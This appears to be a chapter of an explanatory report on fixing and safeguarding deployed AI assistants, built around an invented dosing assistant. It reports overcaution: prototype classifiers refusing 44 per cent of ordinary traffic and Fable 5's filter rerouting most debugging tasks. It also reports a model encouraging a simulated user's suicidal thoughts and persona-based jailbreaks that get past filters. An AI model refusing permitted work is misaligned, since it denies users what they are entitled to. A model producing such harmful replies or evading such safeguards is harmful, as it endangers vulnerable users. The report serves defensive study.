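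Researchers also disagree about whether a direction has a fixed meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work in which researchers combined persona vectors by adding and subtracting them. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work well for their own task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so ordinary ones may behave better. Still, a team that has tested a caution vector at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will double the caution, or that the vector will combine safely with one against flattery.

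Newer techniques may not require collecting examples first. Shone and Dunlap report that in open-weight models, steering with single neurons works about as well as trained methods when the neurons are chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output. The result would still need to be tested.

### Limiting activations outside a range

Lu and colleagues tried to avoid steering replies that are already fine. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. They defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation in the model's ordinary role minus the mean across the characters. A high projection on this axis means the model is behaving as it usually does.

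In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near that end. They drifted away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one of these conversations, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Drift was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (between 0.39 and 0.52), but it did not always lead to them. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

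The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection. With v scaled to a length of 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ standing for the projection of h, the rule is:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. In the invented two-dimensional example, the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). If τ = 4, the careful reply at (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2 and does not move. The careless reply at (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0, so it moves by 3 along the direction to (2.8, 2.9), where its projection is exactly 4.

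Lu and colleagues tested capping with 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best settings for Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a much better trade-off than the AxBench results would suggest. But a 60 per cent cut from a starting rate of 80 per cent would still leave 32 per cent of prompts producing harmful answers. The researchers also chose the settings based on their results on these same tests, so new attacks might succeed more often.

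The floor probably also changes many normal replies slightly. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of all the projections they had recorded, including those from role-play, and that value is roughly the average for the model's ordinary role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's usual activations lie below the English floor, the cap acts all the time. A deployer of the invented assistant in a bilingual city would have to calibrate and test the floor in each language.

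### Activation steering in real products

As of December 2026, there was almost no public evidence that companies use activation steering in customer products. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, list production use as an open problem, and none of the three models they studied was at the frontier. IBM's toolkit, described in *AI Steerability 360* (2026), lets developers build and compare steering methods. But *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries do not yet support large models that run across many processors, as the models behind popular services do.

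Steer, from the financial software company Ramp, is the closest thing to a steering product. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* calls the technique "production-ready" but describes Steer as an experimental platform for understanding models. Ramp cut Steer's start-up time from 1–2 minutes to 5–12 seconds, an engineering improvement that doesn't show that steering makes a model's answers safer. A developer could be steering a commercial model without announcing it, but until one publishes failure rates from ordinary use, deployers have little reason to make steering their main protection.

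### Choosing a method for the dosing assistant

The methods suit different causes, so the invented team should sort its failures by cause before choosing.

| Method | Time and cost | Typical failure | Invented problem it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours; very cheap | The model ignores the instruction, or the effect fades in long conversations | The assistant doesn't ask for a missing unit |
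| Examples or rewards | Weeks to months; needs good labels and wide retesting | Other behaviour changes, or the model learns to please the grader | Repeated errors in converting pounds to kilograms |
| Written specification | Weeks to months; needs a clear policy | The model misapplies the policy, or the policy changes after training | Uneven judgement about when to give a partial answer |
| Activation steering | Days to weeks of research; cheap to run but needs access to the model's internals | Uneven effects, and worse answers at high strength | Gradual loss of caution in long, emotional conversations |

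Suppose the team reviews its 2,000 unsafe conversations a week and finds that 900 involve a missing or ambiguous weight, 700 an arithmetic error, 300 a loss of caution late in a long conversation, and 100 an outdated entry in the medicines database. The right fix for the last group is to correct the entry, not to use any form of steering. That leaves 1,900 conversations.

The new line in the system prompt comes next because the team can try it the same day. If the model follows it in two-thirds of the 900 cases, the total falls to 1,300, still above the company's investigation trigger of 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 conversations a week. Training on weight conversions might then prevent half of the 700 arithmetic errors and bring the total to 950. That estimate depends on the retrained model following the new instruction as well as the old model did, which the team would have to confirm.

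For the 300 long conversations, repeating the instruction next to the user's latest message would be a simpler first attempt than activation steering, and it would work with a model the company only rents. If that failed and the company ran its own model, a caution vector would be worth trying as a monitor. The pharmacists could read the conversations in which measured caution was falling and check whether the vector detects wrong doses before anyone uses it to change answers.

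## Adding safeguards around the model

The changes to the invented assistant's prompt, database and training would still leave about 950 unsafe doses a week. Safeguards, which are measures outside the model, can stop some of these before a patient sees them. A team can add or change safeguards without retraining the model, and a company that rents its model can usually do this too.

Deployers can change some filters just by editing text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) releases a set of safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text. A deployer gives the model a written policy, and the model classifies text according to it. If the policy is too strict, the deployer can rewrite the relevant paragraph.

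Most filters can't correct the wrong answers they block. When a parent gives a child's weight as "44", the best response is to ask for the unit, and only the model can do that gracefully. Safeguards are the better choice when the harm is serious, something outside the model can recognise it, and either the model keeps causing it or people can't wait for a training run.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Cost to legitimate users | Sign that it is failing |
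|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Requests for dangerous help | Refusals of innocent questions on sensitive subjects | Harmful answers to questions it passed |
| Output filter | Bad answers, including honest mistakes | Good answers blocked or cut short | Audits find failures among unflagged replies |
| Activation filter | The same harms, at a lower computing cost | The same wrongful blocks | Detection drops after a model update |
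| Routing to a safer model | Expert help with dangerous tasks | Weaker answers | Ordinary work goes to the weaker model |
| Tool and permission limits | Harmful actions | Extra steps and approvals | People approve requests without reading them |
| Age-based limits | Material that is risky for minors | Adults treated as children | Teenagers still get the material, or many adults appeal successfully |
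| Verified access | Misuse of strong capabilities by strangers | Paperwork, delay and exclusion | Misuse by approved accounts |
| Rate limits | Automated or mass misuse | Heavy users have to wait | The same activity spreads over many new accounts |
| Account suspension | Repeated, deliberate misuse | Lost access after a mistaken ban | Banned users return, or appeals often succeed |
| Human review | Cases that software judges badly | Strangers read private conversations | A growing backlog, or reviewers who disagree |
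| Withdrawal | Serious harm that nothing else contains | Everyone loses the service | Users move to a riskier substitute |

### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals.

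A language model without the usual safety training then wrote questions covering every category, and answers to them. The researchers used software to translate and rephrase this material for variety, and added attacks written by another model and a stock of harmless text. They trained two classifiers on the result, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. The reply classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. The allowed list is as important as the forbidden one, because without it a filter tends to refuse too much.

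To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

An improved version was much more practical. It raised the share of new, machine-generated attacks that were blocked from 14 to 95 per cent. It refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and required 23.7 per cent more computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one strategy that worked across many questions.

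A fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had beaten the prototype completely. A team should therefore test the filter in the live system as well as on its own.

### The 2026 successor

The first filters judged messages and replies separately, but some replies can be recognised as harmful only when read with the message they answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these filters with a classifier that reads both together. The new classifier worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it.

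In the final system, that cheaper filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the model computes anyway. It scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version, and counted a weakness as high-risk if exploiting it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five forbidden questions.

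| System | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in protection is less certain, because the final figure is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. A system no better than the older filters would have shown one weakness or none about 12 per cent of the time. No tester found a strategy that worked on all eight forbidden questions, but experts outside the paid programme had found one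 for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The drop is about a third when measured against the older filters as Cunningham and colleagues ran them. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less often than the final one.

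The same method would work less well for the hypothetical dosing assistant. A model can write convincing examples of forbidden chemistry questions, but if it can't reliably give the correct dose of a medicine, it will mislabel some of its dosing examples. A program that looks up each dose in the formulary would be a better filter for simple cases, and the team could keep a trained classifier for replies that describe a dose indirectly.

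### What a filter costs the people it blocks

Suppose the hypothetical team turns its dosing classifier into an output filter that blocks everything it flags. In the original week, it would block 1,800 of the 2,000 unsafe conversations, along with 9,998 harmless ones, or between five and six for each unsafe one. If one unsafe dose in 50 causes an injury, the filter would prevent 36 injuries that week. But if more than about one in 280 of the people wrongly blocked were injured because they got no answer, the filter would cause more injuries than it prevented.

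Improving the model makes this trade-off worse. After the corrections reduce the unsafe conversations to 950, the same filter stops 855 of them but still blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, nearly 12 for each unsafe one it stops. A team should therefore review a filter after every successful correction, because it may need a higher threshold or may no longer be worth keeping.

Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of conversations about children, as in the earlier flu example, parents and carers receive a quarter of the wrongful blocks although they account for only one conversation in 20.

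A gentler response to a flag would reduce the harm. The invented assistant could withhold the number and show the official leaflet for the medicine, and this would need no extra staff. It could also hold the reply until a pharmacist has read it. At two minutes each, reviewing the 11,798 flagged conversations would take about 390 hours a week, or the work of ten pharmacists. Someone with a feverish child also might not wait for the reply.

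### Why two layers can be weaker than they look

A second filter can catch what the first one misses. The share of unsafe doses that gets through both is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those missed by the second

Suppose each of two filters misses 10 per cent of the invented assistant's unsafe doses. If their misses are independent, the second filter also misses 10 per cent of the doses the first missed, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent get through, or 20 of the 2,000 a week. But if the second filter misses 60 per cent of those doses, 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent get through, or 120 a week. The second filter's overall miss rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

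Filters often fail on the same cases because they share a weakness. Two language models trained on similar text may both fail to recognise the name of a new medicine. The hypothetical team should measure the second filter's miss rate on cases that got past the first, and use that in place of its overall miss rate.

Layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. For the dosing assistant, a formulary look-up and a language model would probably complement each other in the same way.

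Sharma and colleagues tested the layers of their prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts. With safety training alone, about 14 per cent of the prompts succeeded. An input filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output filter let through about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input filter.

Adding filters can also increase wrongful blocks. If either of the hypothetical filters can block a reply and each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, they will block 10,000 to 20,000 harmless conversations a week, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Requiring both filters to agree would reduce wrongful blocks but let through 14 to 19 per cent of the unsafe doses.

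### Routing to a safer model

A system can also pass a flagged question to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. The company said it had tuned the filters conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

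That average covers large differences between users. Anthropic withdrew the model soon after release and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier, which might cause false positives, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026). The next day, the benchmark project BridgeMind repeated its programming tests. The technical blog rentierdigital.xyz reports that the filter rerouted nine of the 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8 and that the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind gave every rerouted task a zero, so the score shows how often the filter intervened, not how well Opus 4.8 did the work. Twelve tasks is also a very small sample, but a programmer who debugs code all day could clearly have had a much worse experience than the average suggested.

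Routing can also hinder outside scrutiny. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Anthropic seems to have responded to some of the complaints. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 uses an activation probe followed by a second check, and falls back less often than Fable 5 did.

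OpenAI reroutes some cybersecurity requests as well. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes three layers in its coding tool: the model's own training, classifiers that send suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the rerouting of every request from an account that is flagged repeatedly. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* notes that legitimate work may set off the filter. The coding tool tells users when it reroutes a request, and they can report mistakes. This notice is important because users who don't know that a weaker model answered may trust the answer too much. For some requests to newer models, users can choose between waiting for extra checks and retrying with a faster model that may be less capable.

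Routing is effective against misuse because the fallback model has less knowledge that could be used to cause harm. But the invented assistant's unsafe doses are mistakes, and a less capable model would probably make more of them. Its team should instead send dosing questions to a simple calculator that uses the formulary.

### Limits on tools, access and accounts

Limiting what a system can do is often more reliable than judging what it writes. Suppose the invented assistant gains a tool for ordering repeat prescriptions. If the pharmacy's server accepts only drafts and a pharmacist has to send each one, the assistant can't cause a wrong dose to be delivered on its own. Patients wait longer, and the protection disappears if the pharmacist starts to approve drafts without checking them. The team could test this by inserting a few wrong drafts each month and counting how many the pharmacist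 stops.

Verified access lets a company give some people, such as defenders who need to study attacks, capabilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI's programme for security work asks individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI ties approval for one level of access, Daybreak Blue, to a particular person or service, workspace, model and product, and requires separate approval for the next level, Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that applicants may have to describe their organisation and planned work, that approval isn't automatic, and that they can use the access only internally. The internal-use rule would exclude a small firm that wanted to build a security product for its customers.

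Rate limits slow the search for weaknesses. Anthropic's paid testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk weakness in the final filter system. If the limit were 200 messages a day, one account would need about two years and nine months to make that many attempts. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could make them in a day, so how well rate limits work depends on the company's ability to recognise accounts controlled by the same attacker.

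Suspension and human review usually go together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software flags accounts or conversations, and trained staff then review them in context, including patterns over time. If they find a serious violation, the company can disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. A reviewer can recognise that a classifier has mistaken a novelist's murder plot for a real plan, but only by reading it, so human review intrudes on privacy more than most filters do.

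If nothing else contains the harm, the company can withdraw all or part of the service. This works only while the company controls the service, since nobody can recall published weights, and it is hardest on the people who rely on the product. In the invented case, withdrawing only dosing answers would protect patients and leave about nine million conversations a week unaffected.

### OpenAI's measures on violence and weapons

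On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced measures that combined many of these safeguards and said they would begin to take effect within weeks. Under the measures that apply to everyone, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when it is available elsewhere online, and will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying these limits hold "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs.

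Other measures depend on the user. If recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if their chats contain no such signs. OpenAI estimates who is under 18 from signals such as behaviour. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

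ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account after several chats end this way. OpenAI bans accounts that break its rules on violence. In the most serious cases it tells the police, which it did more than 200 times between July and September 2026.

The best argument for the referrals is a case in which OpenAI didn't make one. It banned an account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the account's owner was later linked to an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT but doesn't protect the people they may be threatening. In April 2026 OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible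 risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

The loss of privacy can be severe for the person referred. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was using it to write fiction. OpenAI cites the case as an example of a helpful referral. The referral may have saved the child's life, but nobody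 has yet established that it did.

Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, because the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict here as much as OpenAI implies. The answer depends partly on the error rate, which OpenAI has not given. If it were only 1 per cent, the system would misclassify a million of every 100 million adults, some of whom would rather accept a restricted service than show an identity document to Persona. The system can also mistake teenagers for adults and apply the adult rules to them. Protections can fail even for teenagers it classifies correctly, as Common Sense Media's outside test showed in October.

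There is a reasonable case for the limits on information, although the safety gain is probably modest because a determined person can find much of the same material elsewhere. Unlike a newspaper archive, a chatbot can gather scattered facts into one account and answer follow-up questions. Few people need a reconstruction of how a killer obtained a gun. Those who do include historians, journalists and people who work on preventing attacks, and OpenAI could offer them verified access, as it does for security researchers.

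Ending a chat is harder to judge. It stops the model from reinforcing a fixation, but it may also cut off the one conversation in which someone is being urged to get help, and that person can open another company's chatbot within seconds. OpenAI says it is working on these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company says it is still learning to recognise warning signs reliably. Bot Mutiny found no figures for chats ended or accounts paused or banned.

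The referrals cannot be assessed as a whole because OpenAI gave no total for an earlier quarter, no number of users or flagged conversations, and no count of arrests or mistaken referrals. Two hundred referrals could come from a process that finds nearly every dangerous user, or from one that misses most of them and reports many harmless people. OpenAI already publishes comparable counts in other areas. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation and 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026.

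OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful would be the number of conversations flagged, the share that staff judged to be credible threats, the number of referrals by country with their known outcomes, and the share of appeals that succeeded. Even without these figures, the case for referring imminent threats that trained staff have reviewed is strong, because someone could die. The case for automatically ending chats and pausing accounts is much weaker until the figures are published, because no one outside the company can tell how often the software is wrong.

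## Checking that the correction worked

The team in the invented dosing example expected its changes to the prompt, the medicines database and the training to reduce unsafe conversations from 2,000 a week to about 950. To find out whether they did, the team has to measure the new version exactly as it measured the old one.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Before the release, the team freezes the definition of an unsafe dose, the labelling guide and the classifier. It also keeps the baseline conversations, along with their labels, dates and the version of the assistant. With only the final percentage, it couldn't check later whether its raters had become stricter. Pharmacists who know about a fix may expect fewer mistakes and so notice fewer. Mixing old and new conversations and hiding the dates guards against this.

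In the first full week after the hypothetical fix, the classifier flags 10,719 conversations, down 9 per cent from 11,798. This drop understates the effect of the fix, because about 10,000 of the flags in each week are false alarms, which improving the assistant does not reduce. The pharmacists therefore read 1,000 flagged conversations, as they did before.

| Invented week | Flags | Unsafe among 1,000 read | Estimated unsafe among all flags | 95% margin |
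|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 11,798 | 153 | about 1,800 | ±263 |
| After the fix | 10,719 | 67 | about 720 | ±166 |

Detected cases have fallen by about 1,080, or 60 per cent. Because the two samples are independent, their margins combine as follows:

√(263² + 166²) = 311

The fall is therefore between about 770 and 1,390 cases a week, or 48 to 70 per cent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The team can't say that it beat its forecast, though, because 950 unsafe conversations would have meant about 855 detected ones, which is within the margin around 720.

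The 720 cases are only those the classifier flagged. If its recall is still 90 per cent, it missed another 80, and the true total fell from 2,000 to 800, or 0.008 per cent of conversations, just below the company's trigger for an investigation. But retraining may have changed the recall. If it has dropped to 60 per cent, the true total is 1,200, a fall of 40 per cent. To check, the pharmacists could read 20,000 unflagged conversations in which somebody asks about a dose. They would expect to find about two unsafe ones if recall is 90 per cent and about ten if it is 60 per cent.

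### Releasing a fix to a random share of users

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that nothing else changed between the two weeks. If a flu outbreak ended just as the hypothetical fix went out, parents would ask fewer questions about children's doses, and the count would fall even if the fix did nothing.

A random release avoids this problem. The company gives the new version to half its users, chosen at random, and both groups use the system during the same week. With 5 million conversations in each group, the team would expect about 1,000 unsafe ones with the old version and 400 with the new. But if one in 50 unsafe conversations leads to an injury, the 600 extra ones with the old version would lead to 12 injuries. When a team has good reason to believe that a fix prevents injuries, it shouldn't withhold the fix to get a cleaner measurement. It can instead run a sample of current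 conversations through the old version and compare its replies with the new version's.

A small first release is still worthwhile as a precaution, because few people suffer if the new version turns out worse, but it is a poor way to measure a rare failure. If 1 per cent of the invented assistant's users got the new version, and the team compared them with an equal group on the old one, the classifier would detect about seven unsafe conversations in the new version's group and 18 in the old one's. That difference of 11 has a margin of error of about 10. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it tested GPT-5.1 on a share of ChatGPT users. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) cautions that bad replies in sensitive conversations are so rare, and the tests so small, that the results have wide error bars. The company kept measuring after the launch to narrow them.

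Random assignment is easier to defend when nobody knows whether a measure helps and going without it does little harm. Break reminders are a good candidate. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder stopped using ChatGPT within five minutes, according to a Reuters story retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI takes this as a sign that its measures are working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and the story gives no figure for similar conversations without a reminder. OpenAI could get that figure by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of long chats.

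Some conversations should not be used for experiments. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, testers posed as a teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred.

### OpenAI's mental-health update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work in five steps. The company mapped the kinds of harm, began to measure them, asked outside mental-health experts to review its definitions and policies, changed the model and the product, and then measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies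 or advising on the approach.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent for psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overstate the total. OpenAI also expects the estimates to change as its methods improve.

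These rates measure distress among users, which even a perfect chatbot might not reduce much. The update was meant to reduce the share of bad replies to users in distress, but for real traffic OpenAI published only the relative change in that share. A 65 per cent fall could be from 10 bad replies in 100 to 3.5, or from 1 in 100 to 0.35, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still got a bad reply.

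### Why three measurements gave three answers

OpenAI measured the effect in real traffic, through clinicians' ratings, and with an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject.

| Measurement | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic: fall in undesired replies | August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
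| Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | GPT-4o | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Automated test: replies that comply | August's GPT-5 | 92%, up from 27% | 91%, up from 77% | 97%, up from 50% |

The automated results look different partly because they are reported as success rates. For psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent. The same update therefore reduced bad replies by 65, 39 or 89 per cent, depending on who measured it and how.

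The different baselines may explain some of this. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the other two measurements used the GPT-5 of 15 August. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even when judging by the same standards as the other measurements. This is a guess, because OpenAI's table of results has no clinician comparison with the August model.

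The samples also differ, because real traffic includes many easy cases and the other two measurements use hard ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new automated tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, which makes the tests hard and the baseline score low. A student who resits only the questions he failed will probably score higher the second time, whether or not he has learned anything. The same effect probably exaggerates the rise from 27 to 92 per cent, though it could hardly explain all of it.

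Then there are the judges. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, when tossing coins would give 50 per cent (kappa corrects for this). Disagreement on that scale can hide part of a real improvement. Suppose 40 per cent of an old model's replies and 10 per cent of a new one's are truly undesirable, a fall of 75 per cent, and each clinician misjudges 15 per cent of replies at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75 per cent of the time:

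0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

They would mark 43 per cent of the old replies and 22 per cent of the new ones as undesirable, a fall of only 49 per cent. In practice, some disagreements will be differences of clinical opinion with no right answer, so there will be no single true figure to recover.

All three measurements improved in all three subjects. This is good evidence that the update helped, but it doesn't reliably show how much. A company that wants a single estimate of the improvement should have the same clinicians rate the old and new models on a random sample of real conversations, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The clinicians' results for the most serious cases are still worrying, because a drop of 39 per cent leaves 61 per cent of the undesired replies in place.

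### Side effects and relapse

The update may have had a small side effect. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49 per cent for the August model to 52 per cent for the October model, and accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent. A three-point change is slightly more than chance would usually produce with that many questions. The side effect seems acceptable in exchange for better replies to people in crisis, but OpenAI could weigh the two only because it also ran a test unrelated to those replies.

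The addendum does not test for needless refusals. Its main score is the share of replies that are not unsafe, so a needless refusal would count as a success.

Corrections can also wear off when the next model arrives. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, about six weeks after the update.

| Replies that passed OpenAI's hard tests | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
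| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The declines, which OpenAI calls slight, about doubled the failure rate for mental health and nearly quadrupled it for emotional reliance, though both rates remained far below August's level. Early measurements from real traffic also suggested a relapse in emotional reliance, with low confidence, but a small improvement in mental health. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a slower model, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests but better in real traffic, where the measurement had high confidence.

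Such conflicts can occur because the hard tests are close to a worst case, with long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Real traffic is the better guide to the total number of bad replies, while the hard tests show more about what happens to the few people in the worst conversations. A team should set a separate limit for each, so that a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other. OpenAI had added both subjects to its standard tests in October, and the tests detected the decline, but the company released the model anyway and promised further work.

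The tests had also changed. In the October addendum, August's GPT-5 passed 50.7 per cent of the emotional-reliance tests. In November OpenAI reported 68.8 per cent for the same model, so measured failures fell by more than a third without any change to the model. OpenAI had warned that the tests might evolve, and within each document it ran every model on the same version, which is the right way to compare them. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complains that the company gives almost no detail about what these benchmarks test beyond category names, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

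### Safety summaries

Some dangers show only across several conversations. A person may mention a grudge against a colleague on Monday and ask a seemingly innocent question about that colleague's routine on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

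OpenAI combined this with further training and tested the result on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the gains were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, which would still be alarming, or from 60 to 90.

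In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it, because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat somebody as suicidal for as long as the note lasts. OpenAI also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework help. But overcaution is more likely with a crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses, so conversations like theirs should be tested separately.

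In 2025, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within a year showing whether the harms had become less common. The May results don't show this because they come from constructed tests.

### Outside tests of parental alerts

OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

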